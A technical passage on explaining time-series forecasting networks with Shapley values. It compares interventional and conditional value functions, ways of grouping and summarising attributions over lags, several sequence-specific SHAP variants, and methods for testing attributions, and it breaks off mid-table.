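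Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors on the training windows. None of those windows contains the jumps that splicing creates, so two networks can fit the data about equally well and disagree on the spliced windows.

For example, the linear forecasters $x_1$, $\tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2$ and $2x_1 - x_2$ all forecast 2 when both lags are 2, but on the splice (2, −1) they forecast 2, 0.5 and 5. If the lags have unit variance and a correlation of 0.9, the forecasts of $x_1$ and $2x_1 - x_2$ typically differ by about 0.45 on real windows and 1.4 on splices. A nonlinear network is even less constrained, because its slope on unfamiliar inputs needn't match its slope on familiar ones.

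*RelShap* gives an extreme example in which a predictor's output depends only on age for every real applicant. The predictor also has a term that uses life stage, but it affects the output only for impossible combinations of age and life stage. As this term grew, KernelSHAP gave life stage a larger attribution than age for more applicants, although the predictions for real applicants never changed. The predictor is contrived, but no test on real data would have revealed the extra term.

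Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *shapr*, argue that a model's output on implausible combinations of inputs has little practical relevance. This is a fair objection for a forecaster with clean data, because an explanation that uses such combinations depends on behaviour that never affects a forecast. It is too strong if the network may receive such inputs, for instance from a faulty sensor that drops to zero every few minutes.

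A larger background sample does not reduce the jumps between observed and reference values, because it only supplies more references to splice with. Matching the references to the observed window on level or time of day makes the jumps smaller, but the attributions are then measured against the matched references instead of the full background sample.

### The conditional value function

The alternative is to fill in the absent steps with values that are likely given the steps that remain:

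$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

Here $X$ is a random window from the population, and the average covers only windows that match the observed one at the lags in $S$. If the coalition includes a busy hour, the hours around it in these windows are likely to be busy too.

This avoids the jumps but creates a different problem. Suppose a model uses only lag 1, so that $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. The two lags are jointly Gaussian with mean 0, unit variance and correlation 0.9, and both equal 2 in the window being explained. The expected value of lag 1 given lag 2 is then 0.9 times lag 2, or 1.8.

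| | Interventional | Conditional |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both lags absent (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| Only lag 1 present | 2 | 2 |
| Only lag 2 present | 0 | 1.8 |
| Both lags present (prediction) | 2 | 2 |
| Attribution of lag 1 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Attribution of lag 2 | 0 | 0.9 |

With the conditional value function, lag 1 adds 2 if it joins the coalition first and 0.2 if it joins second, an average of 1.1. Lag 2 adds 1.8 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, an average of 0.9. Lag 2 therefore gets 45% of the credit, even though the model doesn't use it.

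Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, give the general formula for a linear model that ignores one of two inputs with mean zero. If the input it reads has coefficient $\beta$, and $\alpha$ is the slope for predicting that input from the ignored one, the ignored input gets $\tfrac12\alpha\beta$ times its own value. (They propose a third value function, which uses a causal graph of the inputs to decide how the absent ones respond.)

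This is consistent with the Shapley rule that a null player gets zero. Lag 2 is not a null player in the conditional game, because learning its value raises the expected prediction from 0 to 1.8.

For a window with 0 at lag 1 and 2 at lag 2, the prediction is 0, the same as the baseline. Both interventional attributions are 0, but the conditional ones are −0.9 for lag 1 and 0.9 for lag 2. The conditional attributions make sense as a description of what an observer would learn, since the lag 2 value raises the expected forecast and the lag 1 value brings it back to 0, but they are misleading as a description of what the model computes.

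### True to the model or true to the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen and colleagues argue that neither value function is right in general. Interventional attributions are true to the model, in that they credit an input only if the model uses it. Conditional attributions spread credit over inputs that carry the same information, which makes them true to the data. The two are equal when the inputs are independent.

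"True to the Model or True to the Data?" supports being true to the model with the example of a bank that must explain why it refused a loan. The researchers trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They then changed up to ten of each applicant's features to their average values, in the order of the attributions. The predicted risk fell much faster with interventional attributions, because changing a feature that the model ignores doesn't affect the prediction. This result was nearly guaranteed, since in a linear model an interventional attribution is exactly how much the output changes when a feature moves to its mean. But that change is what an applicant would want to know.

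The researchers' case for attributions that are true to the data comes from cancer biology. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of the genes plus noise. They fitted a Lasso model, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and ranked the genes by average absolute attribution. Ranking by conditional attributions identified more of the 40 genes. Lasso tends to pick one gene from a correlated group, sometimes the wrong one, and conditional attributions give the others some credit.

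Conditional attributions can even give credit to a variable that isn't among the model's inputs. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model of five-year mortality on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the explanation, it received credit and the importance of the other four fell. This can help check whether a model depends indirectly on a characteristic that its developers left out, such as ethnicity. In forecasting, the attribution of lag 1 can change when the analyst adds lag 3 to the explanation, even if the network uses only the first two lags.

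Jullum and colleagues recommend conditional values whatever the application, and advise against assuming independence. One argument against conditional values is that readers may trust them too much. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, the odds of a more confident decision were 58% higher with conditional attributions than with no explanation, while accuracy was essentially unchanged. The effect may differ for charts of attributions to lags.

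The interventional function is the better default for explaining what a trained network does. If a forecaster doesn't use lag 24, only the interventional function guarantees that lag an attribution of zero. The conditional function is better suited to questions such as which past hours already predicted a high forecast. Stating which question the attributions answer is useful when the lags are strongly correlated, because attributions of 2 and 0 and attributions of 1.1 and 0.9 can describe the same model and window.

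### Estimating conditional distributions for a window

Computing the conditional value function requires the distribution of the absent lags given the kept ones, for every coalition the algorithm evaluates, so a set of references is not enough.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, adapted KernelSHAP to do this. Their simplest method assumes that the inputs are jointly Gaussian. The absent inputs then have the expected value

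$$\mathbb{E}[X_{\text{rest}} \mid x_S] = \mu_{\text{rest}} + \Sigma_{\text{rest},S}\,\Sigma_{S,S}^{-1}\,(x_S - \mu_S)$$

where $\mu$ holds the means and $\Sigma$ the covariances. With two lags of unit variance, this is the 0.9 × 2 of the earlier example. For a nonlinear network, the method draws complete sets of values from the conditional distribution. A variant, the Gaussian copula, keeps each input's own distribution and uses the Gaussian only for the dependence between them.

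Another of their methods makes no such assumption. It weights each training row by how close it is to the observed input on the kept features, with closer rows getting more weight. It then averages the model's outputs with these weights. In the call centre example, if the coalition keeps a busy hour, references with a similarly busy hour at that lag would count most.

In tests with three correlated Gaussian features and a linear model, all of these methods beat ordinary KernelSHAP once the correlation exceeded 0.05. With ten skewed features and a nonlinear model, the best method reduced the average error from 1.18 to 0.20. Aas and colleagues measured error against exact conditional values, so the results show only that KernelSHAP estimates conditional attributions poorly. This is not a defect if the analyst wants interventional attributions.

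Long windows are much harder to handle than ten features. The distance-based method worked well only when the coalition kept a few features, so Aas and colleagues used it for coalitions of up to three and switched to a Gaussian or copula for larger ones. In a window of 100 lags, almost every coalition keeps more than three. If one reference in ten matched the window closely at any given lag, and the matches were independent, finding one that matched at ten lags would take about ten billion references. Autocorrelation makes joint matches more common, but not common enough for a coalition of 50 lags.

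The Gaussian method works better because, in a series whose behaviour doesn't change over time, the covariance between two lags depends only on the distance between them. A single-variable window of 100 lags therefore needs 100 covariances instead of 5,050. But the method can miss important kinds of dependence. Daily stock returns, for instance, are nearly uncorrelated, yet large moves in either direction tend to follow large moves. A Gaussian model treats uncorrelated days as independent, so it would miss this pattern, which is the most important one for forecasting volatility.

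Jullum and colleagues' R package shapr offers these methods and several others. One fits a separate decision tree for every coalition, which would mean about 16.8 million trees for 24 lags. Another, vaeac, trains a single neural network to fill in any set of missing inputs. This scales better, though *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) notes that it needs longer training on complex real data.

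To compare methods, shapr reports the average squared difference between the model's prediction and the estimated worth of each coalition. A lower score indicates a better estimate of the conditional value function, although the best achievable score is unknown. The conditional expectation minimises this score by definition, so the score can't be used to decide whether the conditional value function is the right one to use.

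The software has a function for explaining forecasts. Jullum and colleagues apply it to a two-lag linear model of daily temperature, with the series average of 15.3 as the baseline. For one forecast, lag 1 has an attribution of −5.98 and lag 2 has −4.67. This fairly even split does not necessarily reflect the model's coefficients, because conditional attribution spreads credit across correlated days. The Python version lacks the forecasting function, so someone with a Keras network would have to pass each lag as an ordinary feature.

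### Ruling out impossible combinations

*RelShap* takes a narrower approach by searching a dataset for exact rules, such as each age belonging to one life stage, and allowing only completions that obey them. In its two-feature loan test, 31.8% of KernelSHAP's coalitions broke the rule, compared with 4.8% for the conditional method of Aas and colleagues and none for *RelShap*. The figure was 5.1% for ManifoldShap, which confines completions to an estimated region of realistic data.

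*RelShap* always ranked age above life stage in that test, while the other methods sometimes reversed them. The predictor behaved abnormally only when a combination broke the rule, so a method that enforces the rule exactly was certain to do best. All nine main datasets are tables or relational databases, and no experiment treats its data as sequences. *RelShap* could keep the hours of the day in order or make a running total match its parts, but it would do little about autocorrelation. It finds only exact dependencies, and a busy hour makes the next hour likely to be busy without determining its value.

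Some related methods have been tried on sequences. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) used conditional fill-ins for some of its checks on forecasters that read 24 time steps. The grouped players that Kim and Park used for LSTMs also reduce splicing, because keeping stretches of time whole leaves fewer places for a jump. With ten segments instead of 100 separate lags, the average number of jumps falls from about 33 to 3.

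Chen and colleagues suggest rewriting the inputs as factors that are closer to independent. For a time series, one could describe the window by its oldest value and the change at each later step. If SHAP replaces some of these changes and the series is rebuilt by adding them up, every change still comes from a real window. A network would then receive far fewer abrupt jumps, although the level may still drift to unrealistic values and the attributions now belong to changes instead of hourly values.

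### How redundant lags share credit

When two lags are nearly identical, the forecast can depend on either or both of them. The table shows the attributions for the three forecasters that make the same prediction when both lags equal 2, again with a correlation of 0.9 between the lags.

| Forecaster | Interventional (lag 1, lag 2) | Conditional (lag 1, lag 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $x_1$ | 2, 0 | 1.1, 0.9 |
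| $\tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2$ | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| $2x_1 - x_2$ | 4, −2 | 1.3, 0.7 |

Interventional attributions follow the model's weights, so one lag may receive the whole attribution, the two may share it, or one may receive more than the total while the other receives a negative share. Conditional attributions are split almost evenly between the two lags for all three models, and the split becomes more even as the correlation rises.

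How a model splits weight between correlated time steps is partly accidental. In a least-squares fit with two equally variable lags, the data determine the sum of the coefficients more precisely than their difference, by a factor of $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)}$, which is 4.4 for a correlation $\rho$ of 0.9 and 14 for 0.99. Training settings also influence the split. A penalty on squared weights favours splitting the weight between the lags, because two weights of ½ have a smaller sum of squares than weights of 1 and 0, whereas Lasso tends to keep only one lag.

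In the gene experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced Lasso with Elastic Net, which adds a penalty on squared weights that tends to share weight among correlated features. The interventional ranking then found more of the true genes, about as many as the conditional ranking had found with Lasso. Tuning and fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while estimating the quantities needed for the conditional attributions took six hours. For a neural network, the analyst would have to check whether weight penalties produce the same sharing.

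Shapley values handle redundancy better than removing one input at a time. Zhao and colleagues trained an LSTM on two equally noisy copies of a signal, plus six irrelevant variables, and measured how much accuracy it lost without both copies. When the copies had a correlation of 0.98, removing them one at a time accounted for only 50% of that loss, because the LSTM could still use the remaining copy. Their Shapley values, which divide up the forecast error instead of the forecast, accounted for about 104%. At a correlation of 0.20, the two methods gave indistinguishable results.

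That result concerns the pair's total, which is often more stable than how it is split. In the table, the two attributions add up to 2 in every row. Aas and colleagues suggest grouping dependent features and reporting the sum for each group, but the choice of value function still matters. They explained a mortgage default model whose 28 features, in 12 groups, summarised customers' daily bank balances and transactions. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most under the conditional method lowered it most under ordinary KernelSHAP.

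A larger background sample would leave the table unchanged, because it removes only sampling error. Retraining the network with several random seeds is a better check. If credit moves between lag 1 and lag 2 across the retrained networks while their combined credit stays about the same, the analyst should report the combined credit and not claim that either lag matters more.

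## How are attributions over lagged inputs combined, and what do the totals mean?

Explaining 1,000 forecasts from a network that reads 20 lags of two variables produces 40,000 attributions, one for each lagged value in each input window. Analysts summarize them by adding them over lags, averaging them over windows and converting them to percentages, and the order of these steps can change the result.

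### Signed and absolute totals

Let $\phi_{w,j,\ell}$ be the attribution of variable $j$ at lag $\ell$ in window $w$. The table gives the usual summaries for $n$ windows.

| Summary | Formula | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signed sum | $\sum_\ell \phi_{w,j,\ell}$ | The variable's net contribution to one forecast |
| Absolute sum | $\sum_\ell \lvert\phi_{w,j,\ell}\rvert$ | The total size of its contributions in both directions |
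| Mean absolute attribution | $I_j(\ell) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_w \lvert\phi_{w,j,\ell}\rvert$ | The typical size of the attribution at one lag |
| Share | $I_j(\ell) \,/\, \sum_k I_j(k)$ | That lag's fraction of the total over all lags |

The lag profile is the mean absolute attribution at each lag. Only attributions summed with their signs still add up to the prediction minus the baseline.

Suppose a model that forecasts electricity demand adds 3 megawatts for each degree by which the last hour was warmer than the hour before. Both hours were one degree warmer than their background averages, so temperature has an attribution of +3 at lag 1 and −3 at lag 2. Past demand has an attribution of +1 at each lag.

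| | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Signed sum | Absolute sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature | +3 | −3 | 0 | 6 |
| Past demand | +1 | +1 | 2 | 2 |

The signed sums attribute the whole 2-megawatt difference between the forecast and the baseline to past demand, while the absolute sums make temperature three times as important as past demand. The signed sums describe this forecast better, because both hours were equally warm relative to their averages and the temperature term added nothing. But they don't show that the model is sensitive to temperature, which would matter if the weather changed.

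The absolute sum also depends on how the analyst codes the inputs. If the same model took the latest temperature and its change from the previous hour as inputs, the forecasts would be identical, but both attributions would be zero here and the absolute sum would fall from 6 to 0.

Signed attributions mostly cancel when averaged over many windows. In a linear model, if the explained windows have the same mean as the background, the average is zero at every lag, however large the coefficients. Lag profiles therefore use absolute values.

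### Small errors in long windows

Taking absolute values turns random errors into apparent importance. If a lag has no effect and its estimated attribution has a normal error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average absolute attribution is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.8\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.01$, each irrelevant lag adds about 0.008 to the total, so a hundred of them add about 0.8.

Suppose lag 1 is the only lag that matters and has an attribution of 0.5 in every window. If the total also includes a hundred irrelevant older lags, lag 1's share is only 38%. Explaining more windows doesn't help, because the average for each irrelevant lag settles at 0.008 instead of zero. This bias hardly affects comparisons between two single lags, since 0.008 is small next to 0.5. It mainly affects comparisons between a recent lag and a long stretch of older ones.

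For such a comparison, the analyst can sum the older lags' signed attributions in each window before taking the absolute value. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the hundred lags contribute about 0.08 instead of 0.8. Real effects with opposite signs also cancel, as they did for temperature, so both figures are worth reporting.

When the errors come from sampling, another option is to repeat the calculation and average the signed attributions. Averaging 25 independent runs cuts the standard deviation to 0.002 and the absolute total to 0.16. It does not remove attributions caused by the small weights that a network trained on noisy data tends to put on irrelevant lags. These attributions are correct for the model because the weights affect its forecasts, even though the lags have no predictive value.

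### What an average over windows hides

Suppose lag 24 matters only on public holidays, which make up 5% of windows. Its attribution is 10 in those windows and zero in the rest, while lag 3 has an attribution of 0.5 in every window. Both lags have a mean absolute attribution of 0.5, so their bars in the lag profile are equal. A separate profile for holidays would show 10 for lag 24 and 0.5 for lag 3. The 99th percentile at each lag would also show the difference, even if the analyst does not know which windows to separate.

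The same problem arises in practice with the fraud detector studied in *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020). The detector is a GRU, a recurrent network similar to an LSTM, which reads a bank customer's history of logins, transactions and changes to account settings. It looks for account takeovers, where a criminal gains control of a customer's account. Bento and colleagues explained the first transaction that the network flagged in each customer's history.

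On average, the flagged transaction contributed 0.28, about 41% of the network's score, and the four events before it contributed 0.03 to 0.13 each. Events more than five steps back contributed about zero on average, but many histories had large contributions from events 5 to 20 steps back.

One of the histories that Bento and colleagues examined closely had a score of 0.84. The latest transaction contributed only 0.001, while a change to the account settings four events earlier contributed 0.48. A login and two more transactions had followed that change, so the network had already received enough evidence of a takeover before the latest transaction. Someone who had seen only the averages would have looked for the cause of the alert in the wrong part of the history.

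### Grouping before or after the calculation

An analyst who wants one number per variable can add up the attributions for each lag of the variable, or treat all its lags together as a single player. The two methods can give different results even when both calculations are exact.

Take a model $f = a_1 a_2 b$, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are two lags of variable A and $b$ is the only lag of variable B. All inputs are 1 and the reference is all zeros. The output is therefore 0 until every input is present, so in each ordering the player added last gets all the credit.

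| | Players | Variable A | Variable B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group after the calculation | $a_1$, $a_2$, $b$ | 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Group before the calculation | A, B | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Each player joins last in a third of the orders when the three cells are the players, and in half of them when the two variables are. If A had 99 lags in the product, it would get 99% of the credit if its lags were grouped after computing the attributions, but still only 50% if they were grouped beforehand.

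The difference comes from interactions. The Shapley value divides an interaction's effect equally among the players involved, so when each cell is a player, a variable with more cells in the interaction gets a larger share. The totals are the same whether the players are cells or variables if inputs have separate effects. They are also the same for products of two cells, because the cells belong either to one variable, which gets the whole effect, or to two variables, which get half each. The totals can differ only when three or more cells interact. Recurrent networks probably contain many such interactions, because their gates multiply signals that already depend on several earlier time steps.

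Grouping beforehand is usually better for comparing variables, because a variable's total then does not depend on how often it was recorded. In the example, replacing A's hourly reading with two half-hourly readings that both enter the product would raise A's credit from 1/2 to 2/3 with grouping afterwards, but leave it at 1/2 with grouping beforehand. Grouping afterwards makes more sense when each observation is a separate piece of evidence, such as a transaction or a laboratory test, and the question is how much they contributed in total.

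*ShaTS* (Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó, 2025) compares the two approaches on a network that detects cyberattacks on a small water-treatment plant. The network is a bidirectional LSTM that reads ten seconds of data from 44 sensors and actuators, such as valves and pumps. Some of these need several inputs each, so a window has 690 cells. ShaTS treats each sensor or actuator as one player, while the other approach runs KernelSHAP on the cells and adds up the results. Both use the same background sample of 500 windows.

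The network detected 21 attacks in the test data. ShaTS assigned the largest share of the attribution to a component that the attackers had targeted in 14 cases, and KernelSHAP did so in 6. ShaTS identified the affected stage of the treatment process in 19 cases, and KernelSHAP in 8.

Grouping order may not be the main reason for this large difference. KernelSHAP had 3,428 coalitions to estimate 690 attributions, or about five per player, while ShaTS was allotted 880 coalitions for each of its 44 players. The sums from KernelSHAP could therefore contain much more random error, which would also explain why they were spread so thinly over the components. In one attack, ShaTS gave the targeted sensor a share of 91.7%. KernelSHAP gave it 17.8% and another sensor 17.9%, so a difference of 0.1 percentage points counted as a miss. A test of grouping order alone would need enough coalitions for both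 methods' estimates to stabilize.

The percentages also need care because Franco de la Peña and colleagues divide each component's value by the signed sum of all the values in the window. If a window has only two components, with values of +5 and −4, their shares are 500% and −400%. The problem is small when nearly all the values are positive, as they tend to be in a window that the network confidently classifies as an attack.

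ShaTS is faster than KernelSHAP on long windows. When the researchers lengthened the window from 2 to 60 seconds, the time ShaTS took per explanation hardly changed, because it still had 44 attributions to calculate. KernelSHAP had more to calculate with each increase and soon took more than a second per window, too slow for data that arrive every second.

### Four ways to choose the players

Several methods have adapted SHAP to sequences by changing what counts as a player.

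| Method | One player | Question it suits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TimeSHAP | A time step, a variable, or a selected cell | Which event or variable mattered? |
| WindowSHAP | A stretch of consecutive time steps | Was it a sudden change or a gradual one? |
| ShaTS | A time step, a variable, or a chosen set of variables | Which component or subsystem was responsible? |
| GroupSegment-SHAP | A group of related variables over one stretch of time | Which joint movement mattered, and when? |

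TimeSHAP runs KernelSHAP separately for time steps and for variables, and uses each variable's average over the training data as the reference. The attributions for a variable's cells (its values at individual time steps) need not add up to the attribution for the variable, because cells and variables are players in different Shapley games.

Long histories are a problem for TimeSHAP. The median flagged history had about 139 events, and 32,000 sampled coalitions are a negligible fraction of the $2^{139}$ possible ones. Bento and colleagues therefore combine old events into a single player. Their algorithm works as follows:

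1. Split the history into the latest event and everything before it.
2. Treat the two parts as players and calculate their exact Shapley values, which takes only four coalitions.
3. If the absolute value for the older part is below a threshold, stop and keep that part as one player.
4. Otherwise, move one more event from the older part to the recent part and repeat.

Pruning with a threshold of 0.025 cut the median number of players from about 139 to 14 and raised the share of histories short enough for exact calculation with 32,000 coalitions from 10% to 58%. Over ten runs, the standard deviation of the attributions fell from 1.71 to 0.98 times their mean, so they became more stable but were still very noisy.

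The algorithm tests the net value of the older events, so it can combine important events whose effects cancel. If an old login raises the score by 0.3 and an old transaction lowers it by 0.3, their combined value is about zero and neither appears separately in the explanation. The total is still correct because it includes the combined player's value. A small combined value shows only that the older events have little net effect.

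For individual cells, TimeSHAP first finds the events and variables whose attributions exceed another threshold. It treats each cell where one of these events crosses one of these variables as a separate player and combines the rest into larger players. In Bento and colleagues' illustration, a history with 60 events and 10 variables has 600 cells, but two important events and three important variables leave only 13 players. This works if the important cells are at those crossings. A variable whose contributions at different times cancel could fall below the threshold, and its cells would then be combined with others.

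WindowSHAP divides the sequence into windows of consecutive time steps and treats each window as one unit. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (2025), a version called Dynamic WindowSHAP uses long windows where little is happening and short ones around critical events. The review gives the example of a model that predicts whether a government will default on its debt. A high attribution for the past year as a whole would point to a gradual decline, and one for the last week to a sudden shock.

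Kim and Park argue that methods like these divide the data along only one axis, time or variables, and so break up patterns in which several variables move together for a while. Their GroupSegment-SHAP divides the data along both. It measures the dependence between each pair of variables in the training data, including nonlinear dependence, and groups closely related variables. Then, within each window it explains, it starts a new segment wherever it detects a change in a group's behaviour, so different groups can have different segments. On the electricity-transformer data, the method reduced 896 cells (7 variables at 128 time steps) to about 24 players on average.

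The groups reflect relationships in the data, not in the network. Two variables that rise and fall together share a group even if the network uses only one of them. If the network multiplies two unrelated variables, they are still in separate groups, and their interaction is divided between two players. Kim and Park warn that the groups are not causal.

Players that change from window to window are also hard to compare. Kim and Park explained two forecasts of the next day's return on the S&P 500, one before a fall of 3.63% in April 2022 and one from a calm period. In both, the moving averages of the index had the largest attribution, with −0.009 over the last seven days before the fall and −0.008 over the last ten days in the calm period. The dollar index and oil price came second before the fall, while opening, low and closing prices came second in the calm period. Kim and Park interpret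 this as a shift in the information the model uses. With only one window from each period, the change may reflect a difference between market regimes or just an ordinary difference between two days.

Researchers also disagree over where to cut the segments. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue in *SHAPEX* that equal-length segments can split a meaningful pattern, such as the sharp spike of a heartbeat, or merge it with unrelated data. Their method trains a separate model to learn short patterns that help distinguish the classes, and treats the parts of a series that match each pattern as players.

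Papadeas and colleagues found that equal-length segments usually did at least as well as seven more elaborate segmentation methods, and that the number of segments mattered more than the method. The two positions are compatible, because those seven methods mostly look for changes in the statistics of a series, not for patterns that affect the classifier. Equal lengths are a sensible default when nobody knows the pattern in advance. Shifting all the boundaries by half a segment and repeating the calculation is a simple way to check whether a boundary has split something important.

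### Spreading a segment's value over its time steps

Lag profiles and heat maps need a value for every time step, but a segment has only one attribution for all of its steps. Papadeas and colleagues divide it equally. If segment $S$ has an attribution of $\phi_S$ and contains $|S|$ time steps, each step gets

$$\phi_i = \frac{\phi_S}{|S|}$$

so that the values in the segment add up to $\phi_S$ again. Copying $\phi_S$ to every step instead makes them add up to $|S|\,\phi_S$, and the attributions no longer sum to the prediction minus the baseline.

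Copying can also change which steps look important. Suppose a 50-step segment has an attribution of 0.4 and a 5-step segment has 0.3.

| | Each step, copied | Each step, divided | Sum over all steps, copied | Sum over all steps, divided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50-step segment | 0.4 | 0.008 | 20 | 0.4 |
| 5-step segment | 0.3 | 0.06 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

If each segment's value is copied to every step in it, the steps in the long segment rank first, whereas if the value is divided among the steps, those in the short segment are more than seven times as important as the others. Copying also gives a total of 21.5 instead of the correct 0.7.

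If all segments have the same length, dividing by length reduces every value by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. In Papadeas and colleagues' experiments, dividing made practically no difference to the scores for equal-length segments. It helped most on the eye-movement and Kepler datasets, where some segmentation methods produced both very long and very short segments.

Dividing by length also makes it easier to compare players of different sizes. In Kim and Park's stock example, the moving averages cover 14 cells before the fall and 20 in the calm period. Their totals are −0.009 and −0.008, but the values per cell are about −0.0006 and −0.0004, a larger relative difference.

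The equal division is only a convention. A spike at one time step may account for a segment's whole attribution, and dividing that attribution by 50 produces a low, flat line that does not show where the spike was. Effects with opposite signs inside a segment also cancel. If the two hours of temperature in the electricity example were one segment, its attribution and the absolute sum would both be 0, whereas the absolute sum for separate hours is 6. Absolute totals from methods with different players are therefore not comparable, even for the same forecast.

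### A case from the stock market

Naviglio and Lillo used most of these summaries to study how trades moved the prices of ten Nasdaq stocks in June 2024. Five are large-tick stocks, whose gap between buying and selling prices is usually close to the smallest step the exchange allows, and five are small-tick stocks, whose gap is often several steps. For each stock, a feed-forward network uses the returns and signed volumes of the last 20 trades to forecast the next return and signed volume. Each lag is one trade, not a fixed amount of time.

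The attributions were calculated with DeepExplainer, with a separate lag profile for each pairing of past variable and forecast, such as past volumes and the next return. Each profile was converted to shares that add up to 1, and the shares were averaged over the five stocks in each category. Lag 1 had the largest share in all four pairings and both categories. At longer lags, the shares declined more gradually for past volumes than for past returns, especially in forecasts of the next volume, which fits the tendency of buy orders to follow buy orders.

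Each variable's profile adds up to 1, so the shares show how lag 1 compares with lag 10 of the same variable, but not how returns compare with volumes. A variable that the network hardly uses can still have a lag 1 share of 60%.

Naviglio and Lillo then reduced the 40 attributions for each forecast to three. They kept the return and the volume at lag 1 and added up the remaining 38 as a signed sum:

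$$\phi_{\text{rest}} = \sum_{\ell=2}^{20}\bigl(\phi_{r,\ell} + \phi_{v,\ell}\bigr)$$

As with TimeSHAP's combined player, a value near zero for $\phi_{\text{rest}}$ may only mean that the effects of the older trades cancel.

The most interesting result came from grouping the windows by the size of the last trade and by whether the last return was negative, zero or positive. A single average for each lag would have hidden it. The attribution of the last volume had the same sign as the volume itself and levelled off for large trades. The last return pushed the forecast in the direction of the previous trade if that trade had left the price unchanged, and tended to push it the other way if the price had moved.

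One of two checks that these patterns were not artefacts was a comparison with a linear model on the same 20 lags. Its attributions form straight lines when plotted against the input. Its forecasts, grouped in the same way, were also nearly straight and lacked the network's sharp change between sell and buy orders. Correlation between returns and volumes was therefore not enough to create that change.

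They also compared the network's average forecast in each group of windows with the average of what happened next in the data. The main patterns matched, although for large-tick stocks the forecasts were more asymmetric between rises and falls in price than the actual outcomes were.

Accurate forecasts are good evidence that the network learned real regularities, but they don't test how the attributions divide each forecast among the inputs. Moving 0.1 from the return's attribution to the volume's in every window would leave the forecasts, and therefore their accuracy, unchanged.

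The strongest evidence about lag 1 comes from a model that uses nothing else. Guided by the attributions, Naviglio and Lillo wrote a formula for the next return $r_t$ that depends only on the last return and the last signed volume:

$$r_t = \alpha + A\tanh(\beta v_{t-1}) + \operatorname{sign}(v_{t-1})\bigl[C - D\tanh(\lambda |r_{t-1}|)\bigr] + u_t$$

The first tanh term rises with volume and then levels off. The bracket is positive after a small price move, so the formula continues the direction of the last trade, and negative after a large one, so the formula reverses it. The term $u_t$ is the error. A formula of the same form forecasts the next volume, and an extended version applies both formulas to 20 lags, with smaller weights on more distant lags. The table shows the percentage of variance in new data that each model explained, averaged over five stocks.

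| | Linear model, 20 lags | Network, 20 lags | Formula, 1 lag | Formula, 20 lags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Returns, large-tick | 6.1 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| Returns, small-tick | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Signed volumes, large-tick | 2.7 | 2.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| Signed volumes, small-tick | 9.7 | 11.6 | 11.8 | 13.2 |

For returns, adding lags 2 to 20 to the formula made almost no difference, so the last trade carries most of the information that this formula can use. For the volumes of small-tick stocks, adding the older lags raised the figure from 11.8% to 13.2%. Naviglio and Lillo therefore say that the older lags are not negligible, particularly because order flow is persistent.

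The attributions explain the network's forecasts, which the table shows account for only 8% or less of the variance in returns on average. For the volumes of large-tick stocks, the network did no better than the linear model and far worse than the one-lag formula. Its lag profile for these volumes comes from a model that missed more than half of what was predictable.

"Lag 1 dominates" therefore means that, in these networks and relative to their background samples, the latest trade has a larger average absolute attribution than any other single trade in the window. The other 19 lags may still have a larger combined share. If lag 1 had a share of 30%, the others would average less than 4% each but add up to 70%. The profile also gives no information about trades before the last 20, because they are not inputs to the network.

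A low score at lag 20 is also poor evidence that the distant past is irrelevant, because more recent lags may already carry its information. Suppose each value in a series is 0.9 times the previous one plus a random shock. The best forecast uses only lag 1, so every older lag has an attribution of zero. Yet lag 5 alone could explain 35% of the variance in the next value, compared with 81% for lag 1. Similarly, the size and direction of the latest trade may partly reflect a run of buying that began many trades earlier.

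To test whether a model needs its older inputs, an analyst can retrain it with a shorter window and compare the forecasts on new data. When Naviglio and Lillo varied the number of lags, accuracy improved over the first few lags but did not rise systematically after that. This supports using a short window to forecast the next trade, even if much of the predictive value of the latest few trades comes from earlier trades.

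## How can one test whether an attribution over time steps is right?

Unlike a forecast, an attribution cannot be checked against an observed outcome, so researchers test attributions indirectly, mostly in three ways. They plant a signal at known lags and check whether those lags receive high attributions, compare attributions with exact values for a model where those can be worked out, or replace the highest-ranked inputs and measure how much the model's performance falls.

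| Test | What a pass supports | What else could cause a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted signal | The network learned the signal and the explanation located it | The network learned something else |
| Exact attributions | The software calculates the intended quantity | Very little, because the right answer is available |
| Deletion | Highly ranked inputs affect performance under the chosen replacement | The test replaces inputs in a different way from the explanation |

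Zhao and colleagues used all three on TempShap, their version of Shapley values for forecasters.

### What TempShap explains

In TempShap each cell is a player, and an absent cell takes its variable's training mean. The payoff is the negative squared error of the forecast:

$$v(S) = -(y - \hat y_S)^2$$

where $y$ is the actual outcome and $\hat y_S$ is the forecast when only the cells in $S$ keep their observed values. A positive attribution means that a cell made the forecast more accurate. The calculation needs the outcome, so TempShap explains errors after the fact and can't explain a forecast at the time the model makes it.

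The table shows this payoff for the call-centre window (10, 8), with the quiet mean of 4 at both lags as the reference. The forecast is 8.4 and the baseline is 3.6.

| | SHAP | TempShap if 840 calls arrive | TempShap if 600 calls arrive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
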